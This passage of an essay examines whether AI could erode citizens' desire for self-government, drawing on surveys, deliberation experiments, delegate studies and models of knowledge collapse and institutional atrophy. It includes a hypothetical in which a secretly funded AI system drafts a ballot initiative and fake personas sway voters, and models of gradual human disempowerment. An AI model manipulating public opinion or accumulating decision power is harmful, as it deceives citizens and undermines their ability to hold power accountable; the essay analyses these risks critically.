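The surveys disagree partly because they asked different people. Rasmussen surveyed only voters under 40, and the youngest were the most enthusiastic. On the question about militaries, for example, support was 40% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 30% among 35- to 39-year-olds. But age can't explain all of the difference, because the Global Dialogues participants were mostly young too, and hardly any of them chose to let AI decide.

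The choices each survey offered probably matter more. Rasmussen's question described two possible rulers, human lawmakers and an AI system. The Global Dialogues question also let people choose to decide for themselves with an AI's help, and half of them chose that. Someone who dislikes lawmakers could support AI in the first survey and reject it in the second without changing their mind.

People may also feel differently about an AI that makes general policy than about one that judges them personally. The Rutgers questions were about loans, jobs and parole, where respondents can easily imagine an AI turning them down. It's harder to imagine being personally harmed by an AI that makes "the majority of public policy decisions".

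Some survey questions mix two roles for AI: making decisions for politicians and helping politicians make them. In June 2024, YouGov (2024) told 4,177 British adults about a candidate for mayor in Wyoming who promised to defer all decisions to an AI bot. It then asked what they thought of elected leaders using AI to help them decide. A respondent who objected to the candidate but liked the idea of AI helping leaders had no clear way to answer.

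Careless respondents, and the bots that now fill in some online surveys, can also inflate support for unusual proposals.

### Whether AI is a protest vote

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute thinks young voters support AI rule because they see institutions as so broken and corrupt that putting AI in charge could hardly make things worse. Kendal called this an "AI strong man mentality", but their answers could also be a way of telling pollsters that politicians are useless.

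The protest explanation fits several of the results. In the Global Dialogues, 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Chatbots answer every message, and few members of parliament do. The Collective Intelligence Project itself suggests, in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, that people aren't necessarily giving machines moral authority and may simply be reacting to whatever treats them responsively and reliably.

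*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reached a similar conclusion outside politics. Participants read 30 everyday scenarios, such as wanting revenge on somebody, and chose whether to seek guidance from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. None of the options was a politician, so the result applies only loosely to government.

In the Rasmussen poll, support for letting AI run domestic policy, define people's rights or command the world's armies varied only between 35% and 41%, although these are very different jobs. People who had weighed each proposal separately would probably have distinguished between them more. The similar numbers could reflect a general mood or people clicking "support" without thinking.

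Opinions about AI also follow party politics. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed. The technology was the same for both parties, so people's answers about AI must depend at least partly on how they feel about who is in power.

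Pollsters could test how much of the support for AI is protest by repeating Rasmussen's question with a third option, in which human lawmakers stay but citizens can overrule them more easily. A fall in support for AI from 41% to 10% would mean that most of it had been protest, while support near 41% would mean that a large minority of young voters would rather not be involved.

Protesters still want a say, so they are closer to Leon than to Tom. But they could do as much damage as people who had lost the desire to govern themselves. A vote to punish politicians normally replaces them with other politicians, whom voters can later remove. Voters who handed control of policy to an AI system out of disgust might be unable to get it back.

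### The AI penalty

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied whether people would join a public discussion that AI helped to run. This prospect is more ordinary and less remote than the one people have to imagine in surveys about AI rulers.

A February 2025 survey covered 1,850 people, chosen to match the German adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of twelve, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or spotting disruptive behaviour. Three of the six tasks, chosen at random, were assigned to AI and the other three to human facilitators. After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining such a session and rated its quality, including whether it would make it hard for people like them to be heard.

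People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the *AI penalty*. The penalty was smaller among people who saw AI as good for society or thought of machines in human terms, and larger among people who worried about AI's risks.

The use of AI could therefore be enough to reduce participation. If a council brought in an AI moderator to cope with more speakers, some of its existing speakers might stop coming. They would be mostly people who distrust AI, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide between those who distrust AI and those who don't doesn't match the familiar ones in education or income. An AI-moderated meeting about whether the city should keep its AI budget service might then attract mainly residents who like AI.

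This wouldn't weaken anyone's desire for a say, since the same people were willing to join when humans ran the session. The penalty might also shrink as people get used to AI-run sessions. Respondents only read descriptions of the sessions. They all saw both human and AI versions, and the contrast may have made the AI versions look worse than they would have alone.

### The Habermas Machine

People who used an AI mediator reacted more favorably. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known test in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free discussion.

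The system works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose one that most of them should accept.
4. Members criticise the result, and the system revises it.

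According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 British residents took part in the experiments and rated an AI mediator's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statement. That lead is modest, but an AI can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

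*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups also ended up less divided than they began, and that people approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them. After the critiques, the machine gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

These results are compatible with the AI penalty, because Tessler and his colleagues studied people who had already agreed to take part, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people whether they would take part. An AI mediator could satisfy all the participants and still discourage others from joining.

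It is less clear whether this sort of mediation gives people practice in self-government. Participants had to form an opinion and criticise a draft, which is more than voting requires. But the machine found the wording that opponents could accept, and citizens who never do this themselves may not learn how. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes Volpe's objection that designing a system to maximise agreement misreads Habermas, because Habermas didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. People sometimes discover by arguing that they disagree more than they thought, and a machine that searches for statements people can agree on won't help them find that out.

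### Sending a delegate

AI delegates can also argue on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide a budget between four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and rules on consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an AI delegate interviewed them and then argued for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

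On a ten-point scale, people rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, the delegate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They considered the delegate about as fair as speaking for themselves. Their views changed almost as much when a delegate spoke for them (13.9 percentage points of the budget) as when they spoke for themselves (15.4).

So people slightly preferred speaking for themselves to sending a delegate. They split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried. They were far more open to delegates than respondents in the Global Dialogues, 9.5% of whom would have let an AI attend a meeting for them. The participants had just used a delegate and found that it represented them accurately. They also had little at stake in a pretend budget for AI safety, and might want to attend in person when a decision affected their own street. All eight researchers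 are affiliated with Google DeepMind, which has an interest in AI delegates being useful.

Some participants noticed what they had given up. One felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another said their agent had been "steamrolled". Participants whose agents argued more assertively liked delegation better.

Assertive delegates also got more of what their clients wanted. In 5,947 discussions between delegates for simulated people, those instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less moved the final budget closer to their clients' wishes. Speaking later and asking for specific numbers also helped. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Citizens with equal rights could therefore have unequal influence because of which assistant they used and how they instructed it. Once people understood this, they would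 all have a reason to tell their delegates to write at length and cooperate less.

Low and colleagues went further and opened a public website, Habermolt, where delegates take part in discussions without waiting for their users. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. At set intervals it looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it judges its notes good enough, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. Users needn't know this is happening. A weekly email shows each user the recent action most likely to have misrepresented them, and they can edit or withdraw that action.

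The delegates' opinions were rather similar. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 delegates began their opinions with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that they partly reflected the language model's treatment of the subject and not the users' views.

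Only 33 of the 906 opinions in this comparison came after an interview on the topic. The users were early adopters of an experimental site and may not have cared much about the discussions. But when a system lets people take part without doing anything, most participation may be of that kind.

### Voting for people who stayed at home

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores a form of delegation in which every citizen has an agent that could vote for them. Its researchers trained six language models on Brazilians' policy preferences from the 2022 presidential election and tested how well the models predicted choices left out of the training data. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier related work in which such models predicted a person's choices better than that person's general political orientation did.

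An AI agent that predicts a person's choices well enough could vote on their behalf without being asked. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines whether AI representatives could make up for low turnout in elections by estimating how abstainers would have voted. It finds that errors in these estimates can distort the result under ordinary majority voting, but distort it much less under methods designed to represent more voters among the winners.

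Suppose the imagined city did this with last year's vote on bus fares, in which 12% of residents took part. The result might represent residents' opinions about fares better than the real vote did, but it would hide that 88% of them hadn't voted. Leon stayed at home because he thought the council would ignore the result, and a model voting for him would record an opinion about fares instead of his distrust. Tom would have a vote he never wanted. The city would report full participation every year, even if its residents lost interest in governing themselves.

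### Whether AI brings people in

People who think AI will strengthen participation usually start by pointing out that politics takes time and public documents are hard to read. In the Global Dialogues, 77.2% of participants said that a personal AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part. They often preferred AI's help to a human's, for example on how to spend local taxes (47.8% compared with 28.0%).

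AI can at least leave people better informed about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to research political topics, including immigration and climate change, with a chatbot or a search engine, and tested their beliefs before and afterwards. Both groups learned about the same amount. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, this held even when the chatbots were instructed to be more persuasive. Chatbots that only match search engines won't transform democracy, but they may reach people who would never have searched.

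AI could also help people who lack the official vocabulary that public discussions favour. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* proposes using AI to turn everyday experience into arguments that others will recognise, according to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). A tenant who can describe the damp in her flat but has never written to a council would gain more from this than a lawyer would.

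The political scientist David Altman expects AI to affect direct democracy most. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives, in which people collect signatures to force a public vote, cheaper and more frequent. AI can draft the law, find likely supporters and write a different appeal to each of them.

Altman has long seen such initiatives as a way for citizens to act when their representatives won't listen, but worries about what happens when they become too easy to use. In a hypothetical example set in 2029, a secretly funded AI system detects public anxiety about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations and collects the signatures in days. Fake personas then argue for it across thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote. Every step of the legal process works and real citizens cast the votes, but Altman doubts whether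 this would count as citizens governing themselves. Altman would rather have AI support public discussion, under rules requiring, for example, independent audits.

So far, few people seem to use AI for civic work. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, in August 2025, about half of participants used AI every day for work or personal tasks, but just over 5% had ever used it for civic or community organising. That is a reason to doubt claims that AI was replacing a lot of civic work or creating a lot more of it.

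### Whether more activity means more desire

If AI does increase political activity, the increase may be weak evidence of how much people want a say. Participation is evidence of that desire mainly because it takes time and effort. AI reduces the time and effort needed, so more people take part even if they want a say no more than before.

Suppose a council holds a public consultation, and its 1,000 residents differ in how long they would spend responding, spread evenly from no time at all to 100 minutes. If responding takes an hour, 400 of them respond. An AI assistant then cuts the time to 20 minutes, and 800 respond, although nobody wants a say more than before. Now suppose everyone loses some interest and would spend 20 minutes less than before. The number of responses falls to 600. Although every resident now cares less, the council still gets 50% more responses than it did before AI,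 and would probably see that as a success.

The extra activity still has value. Some of the 400 new respondents always wanted a say but couldn't spare an hour, and for people with two jobs and small children, reducing the time it takes removes an injustice. Taking part may also change people. A tenant whose AI-drafted letter gets the damp fixed learns that complaining works, and Soss found that people carry this kind of lesson from public services into politics.

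But she learns it only if somebody acts on the letter, and that is less likely when participating is so easy. Suppose collecting 5,000 signatures in the city used to take volunteers 500 hours, and with AI it takes 50. The same effort could now force ten public votes a year instead of one. The single vote on bus fares brought out 12% of residents, and ten votes would probably each bring out fewer. Officials would also find it harder to tell a petition that people care about from one that an AI assistant circulated with little human effort. The council would then have a respectable reason to raise the requirement to 50,000 signatures.

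## How a weaker desire could turn into entrenched power

If the council raised the requirement from 5,000 signatures to 50,000, half the adults in the city would have to sign before anyone could vote on the budget. Residents with little interest in governing themselves might not object. But the council's power wouldn't be permanent, because residents who changed their minds a year later could elect a new council to lower the requirement.

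Premise 4 is that a loss of desire for self-government doesn't correct itself, and premise 5 is that citizens can then no longer remove the people in power. A weaker desire entrenches someone only if that person gains from it and the means of removing them decay before citizens want to use them again.

### How it happened in one small city

Bell is a mostly poor city near Los Angeles. In November 2005 it held a special election on whether to adopt its own charter. Fewer than 400 of its about 36,000 residents voted, and the measure passed. The charter freed the city from a state limit on council members' pay. By 2010 Bell was paying its city manager almost $800,000 a year and most of its part-time council members close to $100,000.

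There was hardly any opposition to suppress in 2005, but residents hadn't necessarily lost the desire for a say. Many weren't citizens and couldn't vote, and few of those who could vote knew what the charter would allow. After the *Los Angeles Times* published the salaries in July 2010, residents packed the council's meetings, and the following March they voted overwhelmingly to recall the council. Courts later jailed several of the officials.

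Residents could do this because the council had no control over the newspaper, the state's prosecutors or the right to a recall election. A national government has much more influence over courts, prosecutors and election law, and there is usually no higher government to step in. The same neglect could therefore harm a country much more than it harmed Bell, where it allowed five years of inflated salaries.

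### From fewer participants to changed rules

A loss of interest in self-government would probably damage political parties first. Members find candidates, knock on doors and complain when their leaders go too far. When they leave, the party has to get its money and labour elsewhere. The political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued in 1995 that West European parties had turned to the state for subsidies and had begun to cooperate like a cartel to protect that funding. By the late 2000s, only about 5% of voters in European democracies belonged to a party. AI agents that draft leaflets and answer voters' questions would make members even less necessary, and some leaders would welcome having fewer members to challenge them.

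Unions, tenants' groups and other associations let people act together quickly. Without them, ten thousand people may each object to a new rule and not know that the others do too. Oversight also weakens, since a newspaper can't keep a reporter on council contracts if nobody reads the stories, and an opposition party gains little by exposing a scandal that voters will ignore.

Officials can then change rules without much resistance. They might postpone an audit, sign a 20-year contract with an AI supplier or shorten the period for objections. Each change may have a sensible reason, but together they can remove the procedures that people would need to reverse them.

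The record of European parties doesn't support every step from a weaker desire for self-government to entrenched power. These parties lost members for decades, and several of the oldest then lost power to parties that had barely existed ten years earlier. Italy's Five Star Movement, for instance, attracted many people who had stopped voting. The old parties' weakness may have made their governments easier to remove. As long as elections are fair and the winners take office, parties can lose most of their members without anyone becoming entrenched in power.

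The early steps can happen without anyone trying to entrench power. People stay home because they have better things to do, a newspaper closes because it is losing money, and a council buys an AI service because it works.

The intentions of those in power matter more once citizens want their say back. If the means of removing them have decayed through neglect and nobody benefits from the decay, citizens can rebuild those means, though this may be slow and expensive. Rebuilding will be much harder if a party, a company or a president prefers things as they are, even one that didn't cause the decline and only recently noticed its benefits.

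### An illustration with a threshold

Whether a loss of desire for self-government corrects itself depends on what people do after many of them have stopped caring. As an illustration with invented numbers, let *w* be the share of adults who want a say in collective decisions. Each year, *w* moves halfway towards a target. The target is 0.7 if *w* is at least 0.4 and 0.2 if *w* is lower, perhaps because those who still care can't find enough others to make the effort worthwhile.

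Suppose *w* starts at 0.7 and something suddenly reduces it.

| Rule | After the shock | One year later | Two years later | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.638 | 0.7 |
| Threshold at 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.238 | 0.2 |
| Target always 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.638 | 0.7 |
| Target always 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.613 | 0.7 |

With the threshold, a slightly larger shock permanently weakens desire, whereas both societies are nearly back to normal within a few years if there is no threshold. People who disagree about premise 4 are in effect disagreeing about whether citizens' desire to govern themselves has such a threshold.

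AI would probably weaken people's desire to govern themselves gradually. Suppose that it subtracts a fixed amount from *w* each year, in addition to the movement towards the target. If it subtracts 0.14, *w* settles at 0.42, and would return to 0.7 if the subtraction stopped. If it subtracts 0.16, *w* falls below 0.4 in the fifth year, and stopping the subtraction after that doesn't bring it back. After one year, *w* is 0.56 in the first society and 0.54 in the second, a difference too small to detect reliably by surveying 1,000 people in each.

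The example also shows that premise 4 is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose removing a government takes the support of half of all adults, and the government raises this to three-quarters while *w* is at 0.35. If the target is always 0.7, desire recovers fully but still falls short of the new requirement. A two-year loss of desire is therefore long enough if rulers can change the rules within one year.

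70% of a population can often force a change whatever the rules are, as long as rulers still need their work and obedience. A temporary loss of the desire to self-govern would therefore be most dangerous if people permanently lost this leverage at the same time.

### Whether people want democracy more when they have less of it

Some political scientists think support for democracy works like a thermostat, rising when a government cuts democracy back and falling when democracy expands. In Venezuela, for example, support rose as Hugo Chávez weakened democratic institutions after 1998. Such a thermostat would resemble the rule in which the target is always 0.7.

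*In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2023) corrected data errors in a 2020 article that had found, across more than a hundred countries, that public support for democracy falls when democracy increases. The results barely changed. When a country's democracy score rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), support fell by 0.061 standard deviations in the same year. An equal fall in the score should raise support by the same amount. This effect is small, enough to move a country from the middle of the ranking on support to about the 52nd percentile.

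Even this small effect may not be real. Researchers estimate a country's support for democracy from surveys that ask different questions in different years, so every estimate has a margin of error. The 2020 article treated the estimates as exact. When Tai, Hu and Solt (2022) repeated the analysis in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, changing only the treatment of these margins, the thermostatic effect was no longer statistically significant. It was still not significant when they added about a third more survey data. Claassen's later correction dealt with different errors and doesn't resolve this problem.

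The same problem affects the best evidence for premise 1, that self-governance lasts only if enough people want it. *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?* (Claassen 2019) estimates that if public support for democracy rose by one standard deviation and stayed there, a country's democracy score would be only about a quarter of a point higher the next year, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect builds to about 12 points in the long run, or about 15 among existing democracies. Among autocracies the estimate is 4 points, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

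If those estimates were right, public support would help to keep a democracy but might not help to restore one. But Tai and colleagues found that the effect of support on democracy was also no longer statistically significant once they allowed for measurement error. They suggest that public support may matter only over long periods, and that short-term changes in democracy depend mostly on what elites decide. If so, the ambitions of the people in power would matter more than a few years of public apathy.

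These studies provide little evidence either way about people's desire for a say in government, because the surveys mostly measured approval of democracy. People can also react to a loss of influence only if they notice it. Chávez's attacks on the courts were in the news, but people might not notice that they are gradually losing influence to AI.

People may also react only when the other side is in power. The Niskanen Center's *Does the Public Respond to Threats to Democracy?* (2022) describes research by Sara Wallace Goodman, which found that people in the United States and Europe had strong shared ideas of what a good citizen does, but only supporters of some parties responded to threats such as foreign interference. If so, rulers who gained from a change could count on their own supporters to accept it.

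### Learned indifference in Beijing

The best experiment on whether people can recover a lost interest was run in a dictatorship. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The paper's subtitle, *1984 or Brave New World?*, refers to two explanations for why people under censorship know so little. The state may keep information from people who might want it, as in George Orwell's novel, or people may not want it, as in Aldous Huxley's.

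Access alone didn't lead students to seek out politically sensitive news, which fits Huxley better. The researchers also gave some students temporary incentives to read it, and those students kept reading after the incentives ended. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and became more pessimistic about how China was governed.

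As in the illustration, these students behaved as if there were a threshold. They stayed uninterested when the option merely became available, but a temporary push raised their interest, and it stayed higher afterward. This is encouraging because the push was fairly small. People who have grown up without something may seem not to want it when they have never had much reason to try it.

But the researchers had to encourage the students to read uncensored news, and a government that benefits from indifference has no reason to do so. Chen and Yang also found that the students passed only a little of the news on to others. Using a simple model, they calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the uncensored internet. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who worry about censorship need to think about demand for information as well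 as supply.

The students who learned more were also more likely to plan to leave China. If people who recover a desire for self-government then emigrate, the country they leave may become easier to rule. People can also want to read the news without wanting a say in government, and university students in Beijing may be easier to interest in politics than most people. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that people who ignore a freedom when they first get it won't necessarily stay indifferent to it.

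### Whether citizens' assemblies bring people back

A citizens' assembly gives people a more direct reason to care about politics. Its members, chosen partly by lottery to resemble the population, hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations. If taking part leaves people more politically active a year later, governments or charities could use assemblies to rebuild citizens' desire to govern themselves.

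James Fishkin and colleagues tested something similar with *America in One Room*, which brought more than 500 registered voters together for a weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), they report that participants voted differently from a control group about a year later, and attribute this to greater political engagement. The weekend's effect seems to have lasted through many months of ordinary campaigning.

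However, people who have lost interest in politics probably won't agree to spend a weekend on it. About 30,000 British households received an invitation to the 2020 national climate assembly, and only about 6% volunteered. Organisers can choose from the volunteers so that the assembly matches the country in age, education and even opinions on climate change, but they have much more trouble finding people like Tom, who doesn't want a say.

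Juries reach more of these people because service is compulsory. *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), by John Gastil and colleagues, compares American jurors' voting records before and after jury service. People who had rarely voted became more likely to vote if they had deliberated on a criminal case. The comparison is fairly good, since jurors have little control over whether a plea bargain ends their case before they deliberate. The increase was modest, and voting is only a rough sign of wanting a say. But compulsory jury service seems to have had more effect than compulsory voting did in Vaud, perhaps because a court acts on what twelve jurors decide.

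Scale is a bigger problem. If an assembly of 100 new people met every week in a country with 50 million adults, it would take almost 10,000 years to include every adult. Assemblies could restore a country's desire for self-government only if their members influenced many other people, or if towns, schools and workplaces held thousands of assemblies. The assemblies would also need real authority. If people spend four weekends on a recommendation and the government ignores it, they learn the same lesson Walter learned from his planning hearings.

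### Knowledge collapse

Some researchers think AI could push society past a point of no return. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most careful model of this. The model covers knowledge rather than politics, but it shows how sensible individual choices could leave everyone stuck in a bad outcome.

People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. A voter considering a school bond, for example, needs general knowledge about how bonds work and what the district did with the last one. She also needs specific knowledge about how this bond would affect her own taxes and children. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When she makes an effort to learn, she gains specific knowledge and adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. She has no incentive to make that contribution, because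 she gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

AI then provides the specific knowledge. People make better decisions at first, so they put less effort into learning. Shared knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and fewer people are renewing it. As shared knowledge shrinks, specific knowledge becomes less useful, which gives people even less reason to learn.

In simplified notation, if *X* measures how accurate shared knowledge is, next year's level *X′* is given by

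*1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + s*

where *E* is everyone's effort, *k* is how much each unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and *s* is how fast the world changes. When *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to *X*². The effort people choose to make is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(*α* − 1)), where *α* describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. A low *α* means that people cut their effort sharply when the reward falls.

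Suppose knowledge, *X*, is already low and falls to a tenth of its level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth. If *α* is 1.5, the effort people make falls only to a tenth, so knowledge recovers. If *α* is 1.2, their effort falls to about a three-hundredth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. The threshold between these two outcomes is *α* = 1.25.

Whether there is a trap at zero depends on an assumption about how readily people give up, not on AI's accuracy, so in this model the trap could exist without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues then show that as AI becomes more accurate, society can fall into the trap from higher starting levels of knowledge. Beyond a certain accuracy, it ends up there whatever its starting level.

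Nobody has measured *α* for political learning. A more basic problem is that the model may fit politics badly, because it assumes people learn only for their own benefit. A voter's chance of deciding an election is already close to zero, so under that assumption she should have stopped learning about politics long before AI. Yet many people follow politics out of duty, interest or enjoyment of arguments. AI that makes learning less useful wouldn't necessarily weaken those motives, though it might if it also made politics dull.

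Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, makes the related criticism that everyone in the model has the same motives and nobody's main job is to keep knowledge alive. Real societies have older experts and teachers who do this for the sake of the people who depend on them. Robbins correctly points out that if even a few such people contribute steadily, knowledge can no longer fall to zero. But it could still settle at a low level. When *s* is 1, for example, knowledge can never rise above 1. If dedicated people add 0.1 to it each year and everyone else stops learning, it settles at about 0.27. A few attentive citizens like Priya might likewise preserve a country's political knowledge without being able to win a vote.

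The baseline model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which already looks too pessimistic. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, knowledge can still fall a long way but doesn't disappear. The design of AI systems may matter as well. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a separate model of AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed them back. In that model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improved what people learned, and replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect.

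The MIT Stone Center, which published the knowledge-collapse paper, describes a policy that follows from it, in which governments would first suspend AI agents until people had rebuilt shared knowledge, and then permanently limit how accurate the agents' advice could be. Applying this policy to political advice could make premise 5 more likely, because a government could use its control over the accuracy of that advice to help it stay in power.

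### Delegation and atrophy

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues more directly that political decline would be irreversible. It describes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In that world, AI systems that choose what people see promote whatever causes the most outrage. Officials rush from one visible crisis to the next and hand more decisions to AI because people are slow. Their institutions then lose the expertise needed to challenge the AI's decisions, so they hand over still more.

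Sahoo represents this with an equation for *C*, the capacity of human institutions to contest what AI systems recommend:

*next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)*

Here *D* is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when they don't use their capacity and 0 when they do. If they delegate everything and never practise, they lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year, so half of the original capacity is gone in under four years. Sahoo estimates that decline becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 if the rates of loss are much lower. Because decline becomes irreversible in every version, Sahoo concludes the result is robust.

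The model's irreversibility is robust only because its equation has no way for capacity, *C*, to grow. Even if a country stopped delegating altogether and its institutions practised every day, *C* would stay the same, and with any delegation it could only fall. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model, and changing the rates of loss can't test it.

The outcome changes if institutions can relearn. Suppose, as an illustration, that they regain a tenth of their missing capacity each year while they delegate half their decisions and keep practising. Capacity then settles at about 71%. In practice, governments do sometimes relearn by hiring experts, training staff and taking services back from contractors, although this often costs them more than keeping the expertise would have.

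Sahoo's historical evidence offers little support. According to the paper, inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper also puts this spending at 86% of the federal total in 2007, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Most of the fall also happened before governments could delegate much to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain, that one country is too few, and that smooth equations can't represent revolutions.

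The model still shows what evidence someone needs to argue for a point of no return: either that capacity regrows more slowly than it decays, or that it stops regrowing below some level. For example, an institution that has lost all its experts may have nobody left to train new ones. That would be a real threshold, and researchers could look for it in agencies that have tried to take work back after twenty years of contracting it out.

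### Where a decline would start

Both models start with a reasonably healthy society. If citizens' skills and institutions were already in decline, a smaller effect from AI would push them past a threshold. In the illustration, a society that starts at 0.7 survives a sudden loss of 0.25, but one that starts at 0.6 doesn't.

There are some signs that literacy was already declining. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. These adults may struggle with a long ballot measure and may be quicker to let an AI assistant handle it, though they can want a say as much as anyone.

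A long decline can also be evidence against a threshold. European parties have been losing members for decades, and Americans have been leaving clubs and committees since well before most people had a computer. If the threshold for collapse were just below the starting level, one might expect some of these countries to have crossed it by now. Perhaps the threshold is lower than people fear, or perhaps new movements and angry voters keep replacing what the old organisations lose. They have been able to do so while governments still needed people's work and people who wanted a say could still win an election.

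## Which indicators would show the erosion early

New movements can make up for the decline of old parties and clubs, but only while enough people still want a say in how they are governed. Election offices count votes, pollsters ask about trust, and scholars rate democracies every year, but hardly anyone measures the desire for a say directly or asks the same people about it more than once.

An indicator of declining desire for self-government is useful only if it changes while citizens can still remove the people in power. It should also separate people who no longer want a say from people like Leon, who want one and have given up, and from people who want one and can't get it. Turnout doesn't separate them, since the imagined city's four residents all stayed at home for different reasons. The indicator should also be hard to fake, because governments like numbers that make them look good,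 and AI can now write to the council or fill in a questionnaire.

### RAND's measures of who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, is the most developed proposal for measuring lost influence. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The paper tracks *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement settles the outcome whatever anyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

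Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed (roughly, whether many different groups can settle a matter or only a few), how large the minimal ones are, and who or what belongs to them.

For example, a five-member planning board might need three votes to approve anything. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. If some members start following one AI system's recommendation every time, that recommendation in practice decides their votes.

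| Members who always follow the AI | Size of the smallest coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | How many include the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Two | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a five-member group that decides by majority, if one member follows the AI, the smallest coalition that can win a vote is still three, so someone who tracked only its size would see no change. If two members follow the AI, it needs just one more vote. If three do, the AI alone decides and the other two members cannot affect the result, although the minutes would still show five people voting.

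AI can also gain influence without anyone following its advice. Suppose the board chooses a school site from three that an AI picked out of forty. The members vote freely, but they can't choose any of the other 37 because they never see them. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Their other two pathways are human disenfranchisement, where fewer people take part in a decision, and AI enfranchisement, where AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.

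In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. The coalition need not include an AI. Three ministers would qualify if they could settle any question by agreeing and nobody could settle anything without them. The measures therefore cover ordinary oligarchy as well as rule by machines.

They are also good at detecting changes to the rules. At last year's turnout of 12%, about 6,000 residents of the imagined city could have rejected the budget. If the council raised the signature requirement from 5,000 to 50,000, rejecting it would take at least 50,000 residents. Anyone could find that change by reading the rule book, without interviewing residents.

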